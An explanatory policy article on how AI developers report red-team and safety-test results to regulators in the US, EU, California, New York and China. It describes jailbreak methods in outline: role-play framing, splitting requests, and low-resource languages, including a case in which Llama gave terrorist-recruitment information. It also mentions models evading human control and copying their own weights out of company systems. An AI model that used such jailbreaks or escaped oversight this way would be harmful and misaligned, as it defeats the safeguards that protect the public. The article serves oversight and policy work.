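# Reporting AI red-team results to regulators: evaluators, anomalous findings and raw data

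## What are red-team results, and how did governments come to ask for them?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, including whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could evade human control. Much of this testing takes place inside the companies or at their invitation, so governments have to ask for the results. The United States first required companies to report their results in January 2024. People still disagree about what a proper report should contain. A developer can send only a score, or it can also say who did the testing and what ties they had to the company, report the odd results that its summary would leave out, and keep or hand over the underlying records.

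American officials asked for the results of "red-team testing". The phrase has a narrow and a wide meaning, and which one is used affects what a regulator receives.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and uplift studies

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers attack a system to see whether they can get in. With an AI model, the attack is mostly conversation. Testers receive a list of things the model should not do and prompt it repeatedly, changing their approach when it refuses, until it does one of them or time runs out. If the model refuses a direct request for a nerve agent recipe, a tester might ask again in the voice of a novelist, in small pieces, or in another language. A prompt that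 gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

The US government's definition is broader. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws range from discriminatory outputs to the risks of deliberate misuse.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is sound or that the testers lacked the time or expertise, in chemistry for example, to find a weakness. CSET therefore advises readers to treat red-team results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions and never as an assurance of safety. At a workshop CSET held in December 2024, researchers, officials and company staff acknowledged that the field has no settled best practices for red-teaming. So an outsider can learn very little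 from a report that a red team found no serious problem without knowing who was on the team and what they tried.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Testers give it to every model in the same form, without trying to trick the model, and a program can usually mark the answers. METR, a Berkeley research non-profit, tests AI models for abilities that could threaten public safety. Its letter *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) includes several examples of benchmarks. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge, and Cybench is a collection of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. The score is a percentage, which makes it easy to compare two models, or the same model before and after a change. But a student who passes a multiple-choice virology exam can't necessarily grow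 a virus, and a high score on WMDP-Bio doesn't show how much practical help a model could give.

An uplift study tries to close that gap by experimenting on people. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. CBRN uplift is the same quantity where the task concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers give one group the model, withhold it from a comparable group, set both the same task, and compare the scores:

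uplift = (average score with the model) − (average score without it)

Suppose people with a search engine get 30% of the steps in a planning exercise right and people with the model get 45%. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or 50% relative to the first group's score. One report on the experiment could give the first number and another the second, and a reader who saw only the numbers would think the reports described quite different models.

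The design of a study matters as much as how its results are calculated. METR wanted reports of uplift results to include the types of question, participants' time and experience, the software built around the model (its "scaffolding"), and whether the developer had trained the tested model not to refuse harmful requests, because each of these can change the result. A model that refuses half the questions will show little uplift, and so will a capable model if participants had only an hour to learn how to use it.

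The three kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A model may do very well on WMDP-Bio yet refuse almost every dangerous request in ordinary use. A red team may then find a jailbreak that defeats the refusals four times out of five. An uplift study may show that the extracted answers do not help a novice much, because the laboratory work is the hard part. A regulator who receives only one of the three figures could be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it is.

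In official usage, however, "red-teaming" covers several kinds of test. CSET found that people often use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. When METR advised the government on what red-teaming results to request, its list for biology included two benchmarks, an uplift study, and the share of attempts in which a jailbreak draws out harmful information. A "red-team result" in a report to a regulator may therefore be a benchmark score, a comparison between two groups of people, or an account of an attack that worked.

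### An executive order and a Korean War statute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to provide information on an ongoing basis. The order defines these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The first example in the Federal Register text is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, known as CBRN uplift. The definition covers such models even if their developers have added safeguards against misuse, such as refusals.

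A president generally needs a statute to compel private firms to report. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. Section 705 of that Act lets the president require reports and records from companies for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support the national defence. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, explained that governments had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries. Reporting with no end date was new, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these surveys, had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

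Critics thought it an abuse of the Act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the Act is an emergency statute and should not be used in peacetime outside defence production. Bullock granted that the policy could be called unwise but found the legal argument weak. Congress had repeatedly widened the statute's definition of "national defense", which now includes critical infrastructure and homeland security, and the Act does not require a survey to end. He added that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies, and none seemed inclined to sue.

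BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, just before the order's 90-day deadline. Three days later Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department body, still had to write one. Because the first compulsory reports came from companies that were free to test in their own way, BIS probably could not have compared one company's results with another's.

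### The proposed rule, step by step

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed making the survey a standing requirement. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have added section 702.7 to the regulations on industrial surveys.

The duty would have been triggered by training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations, or by acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. A cluster running at exactly that peak would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The duty would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and any person located in the United States. BIS excluded models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and planned a separate survey for them.

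Each quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS to report any covered activity it planned for the following six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them all. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and BIS could repeat that demand until it was satisfied. If the answers were complete but unclear, BIS could ask further questions, which the company would have to answer within seven days unless it got an extension. A company that stopped all covered activity would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

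Bullock noted that non-compliance could bring civil and criminal penalties. This was the main change from the voluntary commitments of the time, under which companies decided what to share and when.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. An estimate this low suggests that BIS expected summaries rather than archives of every exchange between testers and models, though the agency did not say so.

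### What counted as "results"

BIS had to ask companies about four topics: their training activities and how they protected them, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected those, red-teaming, and any other information bearing on safety, reliability or national security. For red-teaming, the Federal Register text calls for "the results" of a model's performance in relevant tests and a description of the measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

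The rule defines many terms, including which territories count as part of the United States, but it does not define "results". It does not mention who the testers were, whom they worked for, results that a company set aside as flukes, or the data from which the company calculated its figures. On the plain wording, a developer could have complied by submitting a table of percentages.

BIS could have asked for more. The draft required its questions to cover the four topics but said they "may not be limited to" them, which Bullock read as giving the agency extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information. An official who found a table of percentages unhelpful could have written back to ask who ran the tests. But a company that is first asked about discarded runs in a follow-up question, with seven days to reply, may no longer have them. A standing requirement to report those runs would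 lead companies to keep them.

### What outsiders wanted BIS to add

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. On that last day the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, filed the proposal that bears most directly on this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) makes five recommendations. In the second, the institute asked BIS to require three additions to any red-team report:

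- anonymised profiles of the evaluators, covering their expertise and any ties to the developer;
- anomalous results, with a label where the evaluators considered them outliers;
- the raw data from the exercise.

The institute also recommended that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery and keep BIS informed about their safety and security practices. It wanted a confidential channel for employees to report risks without going through their employer. Its last two recommendations were a national registry of large collections of advanced chips and technical standards to verify the registry.

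METR filed on the same day and worked at the level of wording. METR had three changes to the red-teaming clause. It wanted the clause to refer to NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk, so that companies would test along similar lines. It also wanted the clause to name particular dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. BIS had listed these in its explanatory preamble but left them out of the operative text. (Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are absent from both lists, although the rule's own definition of a dual-use foundation model includes them.)

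METR's remaining change was to replace "improve performance" with "improve safety" where BIS had asked companies to describe mitigations "to improve performance on these red-team tests". On many such tests, a higher score indicates a more dangerous model. If a test measures how well a model assists with biological weapons development, for example, "improve performance", read literally, means making the model more dangerous. A bare score can easily mislead for the same reason. A regulator who reads "performance rose from 40% to 70%" also needs to know whether a higher score on that test means more danger or less.

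METR and the Future of Life Institute both thought that a score needs context. METR asked for named benchmarks and the conditions of each uplift study, and the only people whose experience its letter mentions are the participants in those studies. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the testing method on record, but it asked about the evaluators, their interests, and the material behind the averages as well, none of which METR requested in its letter.

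The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focused more on who could report to BIS and when. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends a voluntary route for individual employees and third parties to report, and ad-hoc reports for sudden breakthroughs that a quarterly schedule would miss. It also recommends a process involving many parties to develop reporting standards, and clear criteria for passing safety-critical information from BIS to other bodies. The Future of Life Institute's comment also called quarterly notices too slow and asked for a channel that bypassed company management. None of IAPS's four recommendations deals with evaluator profiles, outliers or raw data, though the standards process, whose content IAPS left open, could have covered them.

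The companies, by contrast, wanted the requirements eased slightly. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of what it sent. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. That request would have been hard to reconcile with a demand for every outlier and raw record, which are far from standardised. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting as such.

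### The end of the order, and of the rule

In October 2024, Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump changed course on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. A presidential letter to Congress that March, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the revocation.

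That removed the instruction BIS had been acting on. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so BIS could have continued under the statute alone, but the agency never made the rule final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. More decisively, the eCFR's *Title 15*, part of the government's online edition of the federal regulations, shows that on 20 July 2026 the part on industrial surveys still ended at section 702.6, so the proposed section 702.7 had not been added. BIS appears never to have published a formal withdrawal. The proposal lapsed, along with the Future of Life Institute's additions.

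The US government became interested in test results again after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The news alarmed officials who had until then shown little desire for safety rules. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes how Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order relies on companies' cooperation and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the order, developers may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The researchers expect that companies that take part could face more probing questions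 about their red-teaming results, though companies can avoid those questions by declining to take part.

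## What does a government gain from seeing the results?

A test result helps a government only if it could change something the government does. In the Federal Register preamble to its 2024 proposal, BIS gave one reason for wanting the results that had little to do with misuse. American manufacturers were building AI models into aircraft, sensors and security software, and BIS argued that officials needed to know which models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone. BIS also wanted red-team results to help officials decide whether to counteract a dangerous capability, whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, and whether to invest in the defence industry.

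### Decisions the results could change

The most immediate decision is whether to press a developer for stronger safeguards before it releases a model. For that, officials need to know both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how often testers get past them. A reliable jailbreak is a much stronger reason to delay the release if the model also gives novices a lot of uplift.

Results have led to changes of this kind. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, to test and improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models without any guardrails, so researchers could study both the danger and the protection. However, these researchers did the testing themselves, and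 an official who only receives a document has less information.

Results from several companies also let a government decide which developer to look at first. A company can test a rival's released products, but not the rival's unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, proposed that a central body compare companies' safety reports and build a common risk scale from them. The scale would measure how much more a motivated person could do with each model than with the internet alone.

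Governments already have some comparable data. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a competition covering 13 frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's own tests since November 2023. The institute found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The models in each publication can be compared because they all faced similar tests, which BIS could not assume in its 2024 survey.

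A government can also combine test results with intelligence that developers don't have. Suppose a developer finds that its model helps with one difficult step in growing a pathogen. The developer can't know whether any terrorist group is stuck on that step, but an intelligence agency might know, and could then treat the finding as urgent. NIST describes a taskforce called TRAINS, which was set up for joint work of this kind and chaired by CAISI's predecessor. Its first members included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

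Early results give officials time to prepare defences, such as warning hospitals and software makers to fix a weakness before many attackers can exploit it. Officials might have four to seven months. UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were that far behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported the finding in its August 2026 newsletter.

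BIS's quarterly timetable would have been slow for a gap that short. A company that discovered a new hacking ability in a released model just after one notice could have taken four months to describe it to BIS, which is as long as the lower estimate of the gap.

Officials can also use results to hold a developer to its own safety policy. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the levels of danger the company will watch for and what it will do when a model reaches one. With the test results, a regulator can check whether a model reached one of these levels and whether the company then did what it promised. If the company didn't, the regulator could open an investigation.

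That only works if the promise is definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its commitment to share information with governments and other companies, because the wording was vague. The commitment applied only if the company judged that a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and even then it read "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Because the company promised only to aim to share, a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken its commitment.

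In the longer term, results can inform the next law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents California's AI safety law as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, since companies must disclose the basis for their safety practices and government bodies can check it.

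*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a broader argument about automated decision-making systems. It treats the public as an employer and the developer as an employee whose work the employer can't easily observe, and argues that trade secrecy claims can hide conduct that harms the public. Disclosure may therefore be justified even when the worry about secrets is genuine. For tests about weapons, a leak could do far more damage, so the argument supports confidential reports to a government more strongly than it supports publication.

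### Reports that officials can't read, or that others misread

All of these uses assume that someone in government understands the report. An official with no biologist to consult may not know whether a score of 45% on a planning exercise is alarming. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says a government recipient needs the security to protect what it receives, the technical competence to analyse it, the resources and legal power to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. The paper calls this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. It suggests that biological findings could go to biosecurity agencies and hacking results to cybersecurity agencies, so that one office doesn't have to understand everything.

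New York is trying to get the expertise from a university. The state has a new office to oversee large AI developers, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the companies' safety frameworks. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet tell how well the arrangement works.

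People outside government may also mistake a filed report for official approval. The White House's voluntary review of new models is especially easy to misread this way. The Center for AI Safety reported that officials briefed AI companies on the review in August 2026 but did not plan to release the details. A company can truthfully announce that the government examined its model for 30 days, but its customers can't find out what the examiners tested or whether anything worried them. An agency can say each time that receiving a report does not mean endorsing it, though that may not stop a company from advertising the review.

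### The incentive not to look

A more serious objection is that a duty to disclose bad results could discourage developers from looking for them. BIS's proposal was vulnerable to this. In the preamble, BIS asked for the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted", but the rule set no minimum amount of testing, so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to send.

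Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a thorough biological-weapons test that costs $1 million (all figures here are invented). It expects an 80% chance of a reassuring result, which would bring in business worth $3 million, and a 20% chance of an alarming one. The developer loses nothing by keeping quiet about an alarming result, because customers can't tell whether a silent company found a danger or never looked.

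If the developer may keep an alarming result secret, the test is worth running:

0.8 × $3 million − $1 million = +$1.4 million

Now suppose that it must disclose the result, and that an alarming one would cost it $10 million in delays and lost sales:

0.8 × $3 million − 0.2 × $10 million − $1 million = −$0.6 million

Not testing is worth zero to the developer under both rules, so it tests only under the first, which lets it hide bad news. The public then hears only good news, but the developer at least learns of the danger and can fix it. Under the second rule, nobody learns of the danger because the developer doesn't test.

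A developer is more likely to test badly than to skip testing. It could hire testers who know little biology, or give them only an afternoon, and then disclose everything they found. The report would be complete and reassuring, but the government would learn very little from it.

The economics behind the example is well established as theory. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can choose to investigate the risks of their products. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better, because consumers can use what the firms know. But firms gather more information when they can withhold bad news, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

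The result depends on who pays for harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) report that it also holds under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so it gains nothing by hiding a risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. An AI developer that expected to pay for every attack its model assisted would want to know about the danger. But the damage from a biological attack could exceed what any company can pay, which would weaken that incentive.

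Economic models also disagree about mandatory disclosure. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) presents a model in which voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information and mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. So a fall in testing is not always a loss. It matters most for tests that would lead a developer to fix something, as tests for dangerous capabilities often would.

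These mathematical models don't measure how much firms in any industry cut back on testing when disclosure became compulsory. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose may deter some AI developers from rigorous testing, but give no example of it happening. The incentive to test less is plausible, but its size is unknown, so the objection supports designing a reporting duty carefully more than it supports having none.

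### Keeping developers testing

Three common replies to the objection are to require a minimum of testing, protect companies that report in good faith, and penalise those that don't test. The last two directly change the sums in the example.

| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| May hide a bad result | +$1.4m | 0 | Tests |
| Must report it | −$0.6m | 0 | Doesn't test |
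| Must report it, with protection that halves the cost of a bad result | +$0.4m | 0 | Tests |
| Must report it, with a $1m fine for not testing | −$0.6m | −$1m | Tests |

Under a required minimum, a developer can't choose to test less. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a proposal for a minimum duration of testing before a frontier model's release, including time for outside researchers. The agency favoured requiring independent evaluations where they are warranted. It also recorded objections, chiefly that there are few agreed standards and that audits are expensive for small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a start-up but little for the companies that train the largest models. The greater weakness of a minimum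 duration is that a company can meet it with poor testing.

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal provisions that protect companies from liability arising from their reports. They model these on existing provisions in environmental and financial regulation. Protecting the act of reporting removes a reason for companies to stay ignorant. But if the protection also covers harm from a model that a company released despite an alarming result, the company could use its report as a defence.

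Penalties need to cover companies that fail to test, as well as those that report falsely. Kolt and colleagues recommend sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, but these wouldn't apply to a company that truthfully reports having done no tests. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would address this by requiring developers to test their frontier models, be open about the findings and have the models independently evaluated, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As of late November 2026, no federal proposal of this kind had become law.

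A duty to report would not change the developer's incentives if it carried no penalty. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the White House had declared the disclosure of security incidents mandatory. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

### A government exercise that found 139 weaknesses

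Even a government that has good results may not use them. In October 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI testing, ran a red-teaming exercise with a US government partner at a security conference in Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, does not name the partner, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies it as NIST.

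Four companies submitted AI products for testing. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 best performers in an earlier online contest and asked them to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI. The testers also had to judge whether the guidance was useful for this kind of testing.

According to The Decoder, the red-teamers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, when they prompted Meta's Llama model in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, it shared information about joining terrorist groups. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to work with.

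The government did not publish the report. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and suggested that the date, January 2025, hinted at the reason. WIRED broke the story in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter who said officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed. A former NIST employee said such studies had also been very hard to release under President Biden. NIST did publish related work, an account of the earlier contest's parent programme, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

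Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four companies could have fixed their own products, and officials may have used the findings privately. But other developers, whose models might have failed in the same languages, had no report to check their models against. In July 2025, six months after the testers finished their report, the new administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of red-teaming.

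## What must developers hand over today?

As of late November 2026, governments impose two kinds of reporting duty on AI developers. A duty to report test results applies to every new model a law covers, even one that did well in all its tests. A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, such as an injury or a break-in. Officials who receive only incident reports may not hear about a dangerous ability until someone has used it.

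The European Union, China and some American states require developers to report test results, in very different amounts of detail. The US federal government doesn't, but in October 2026 it began to insist on incident reports.

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

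The article doesn't specify what an account of the tests should contain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

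A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. Among other things, the report must contain:

- all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people;
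- an estimate of each risk, comparing the model with its safeguards in place to the model at its most capable;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an explanation of how the company decided to release the model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- any available reports from outside evaluators or, if the company used none, a justification for that.

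This is far more than "the results" that BIS planned to request, and it includes most of the context METR wanted BIS to collect.

The Code only partly covers the Future of Life Institute's three additions. The company must describe the access and resources it gave to internal and external testers, and explain why it chose the external ones. The required contents don't include the testers' financial ties to the company. For raw data, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

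The Code requires developers to report all relevant results, plus any individual run that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk. It has no separate rule for anomalous results, but a strange run that points to a new danger should reach the AI Office under these requirements. However, the developer decides which results are relevant. If its staff attribute the run to a software fault and discard it, they don't have to list it among the exclusions, so the AI Office may never learn of it.

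The rules on timing leave another gap. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime it must provide an interim report with its reasons for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but this doesn't have to include the full test documentation. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office sees its detailed test results.

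Companies must submit the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require some. This exception could affect the most sensitive tests. For example, an American developer that had tested its model on classified nuclear questions might be legally barred from sending the results to Brussels.

Signatories must update the report if something seriously undermines their case for release, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their tests and the results for ten years after the model goes on the market. That rule sets no period for keeping the test transcripts.

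The Act carries fines, although the Code itself does not. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models itself, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for answering a request with incomplete or misleading information, so a developer risks a fine if it conceals a result that an official has asked about.

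### Summaries in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

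The law requires only "summaries", so a developer could report that it had tested a model for biological uplift, found no significant increase over internet search, and involved two outside organisations. The law wouldn't oblige it to name the organisations, disclose what it paid them, mention any discarded runs or hand over the data. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who has only the summary will struggle to show that it is misleading.

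Developers publish most of this information, and the state receives little else. One exception is that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The models a company uses internally may be more capable than any it sells.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore recover what was removed from a document, but not test data that was never in one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face these duties, so these companies may worry more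 about the publicity than the fine.

*Trust but Verify* presents the light reporting duty as a deliberate choice, made because companies hold most of the technical expertise. The Carnegie researchers acknowledge that the government's part, verifying companies' claims, is unfinished. California still has to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be, strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

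New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors proposed a stricter law, but the amended version closely follows California's and requires summaries instead of full test results. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, all three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular benchmarks into a statute, but not a reason to avoid asking who ran a test or which runs the company excluded, because those questions apply to any test.

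### China's signed assessment

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires a security assessment from companies that offer generative AI services to the public if those services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file the assessment with the cyberspace authorities as part of registering a service.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out what to test. The company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Human reviewers had to find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The company also had to check that the model refused questions it should refuse and answered those it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same topics since November 2025.

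Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside body. The company recorded a separate result for each requirement and attached supporting evidence. For a self-assessment, at least three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the overall assessment, and the person in charge of its legality section. Officials therefore knew which managers to hold responsible, but they could not judge the testers' skill from the signatures.

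The assessment also differs in purpose from the European and American reports, since it mainly covers what a service might say to the public, including political content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A model could pass without anyone measuring whether it helps a novice make a weapon.

### Voluntary access in Washington

The US federal government has mostly sought access to the models themselves. In May 2026 the Commerce Department expanded a voluntary programme in which CAISI tests models before release. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to take part, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

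Officials learn different things from testing a model than from reading a report on it. Government testers can run their own experiments, so they don't have to trust the company's score. But they have only a few weeks, while the company's staff may have worked with the model for months. Unless the company also shares its own results, the government can't learn what those staff found or which odd results they set aside.

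The June 2026 executive order, with its 30-day voluntary review, relies on the same kind of access. In August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that White House cybersecurity officials had settled the outline of a framework for this testing. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies consulted on the unpublished text were essentially relying on memory after seeing a draft, sending back changes and then attending a presentation. The framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before release.

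On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order he signed the same day directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits of their most advanced models. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court could then consider a developer careless for skipping an audit that its competitors had promised to undergo.

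The table compares what each regime requires developers to report about their tests. Its last row combines the CAISI agreements with the June review, since both give the government access to models.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Test results or only a summary | Evaluator identity | Conflicts of interest | Anomalous results | Raw data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | AI Office | All relevant results | Reasons for choosing outside evaluators | No requirement | Runs important to a risk; no list of exclusions | At least five random samples per relevant test; more on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
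| California SB 53 | The public; the state for internal use | Summary | Extent of third-party involvement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and the state | Summary | Extent of third-party involvement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| China, under the 2024 document | Cyberspace authorities | Result for each requirement | Responsible managers sign | No requirement | No requirement | Supporting evidence | Warning; suspension of the service in serious cases |
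| CAISI agreements and June 2026 order | Government tests the model itself | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | None; voluntary |

### Deadlines for incident reports

The rules on incidents are more precise about time. Signatories of the European Code must send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
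- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

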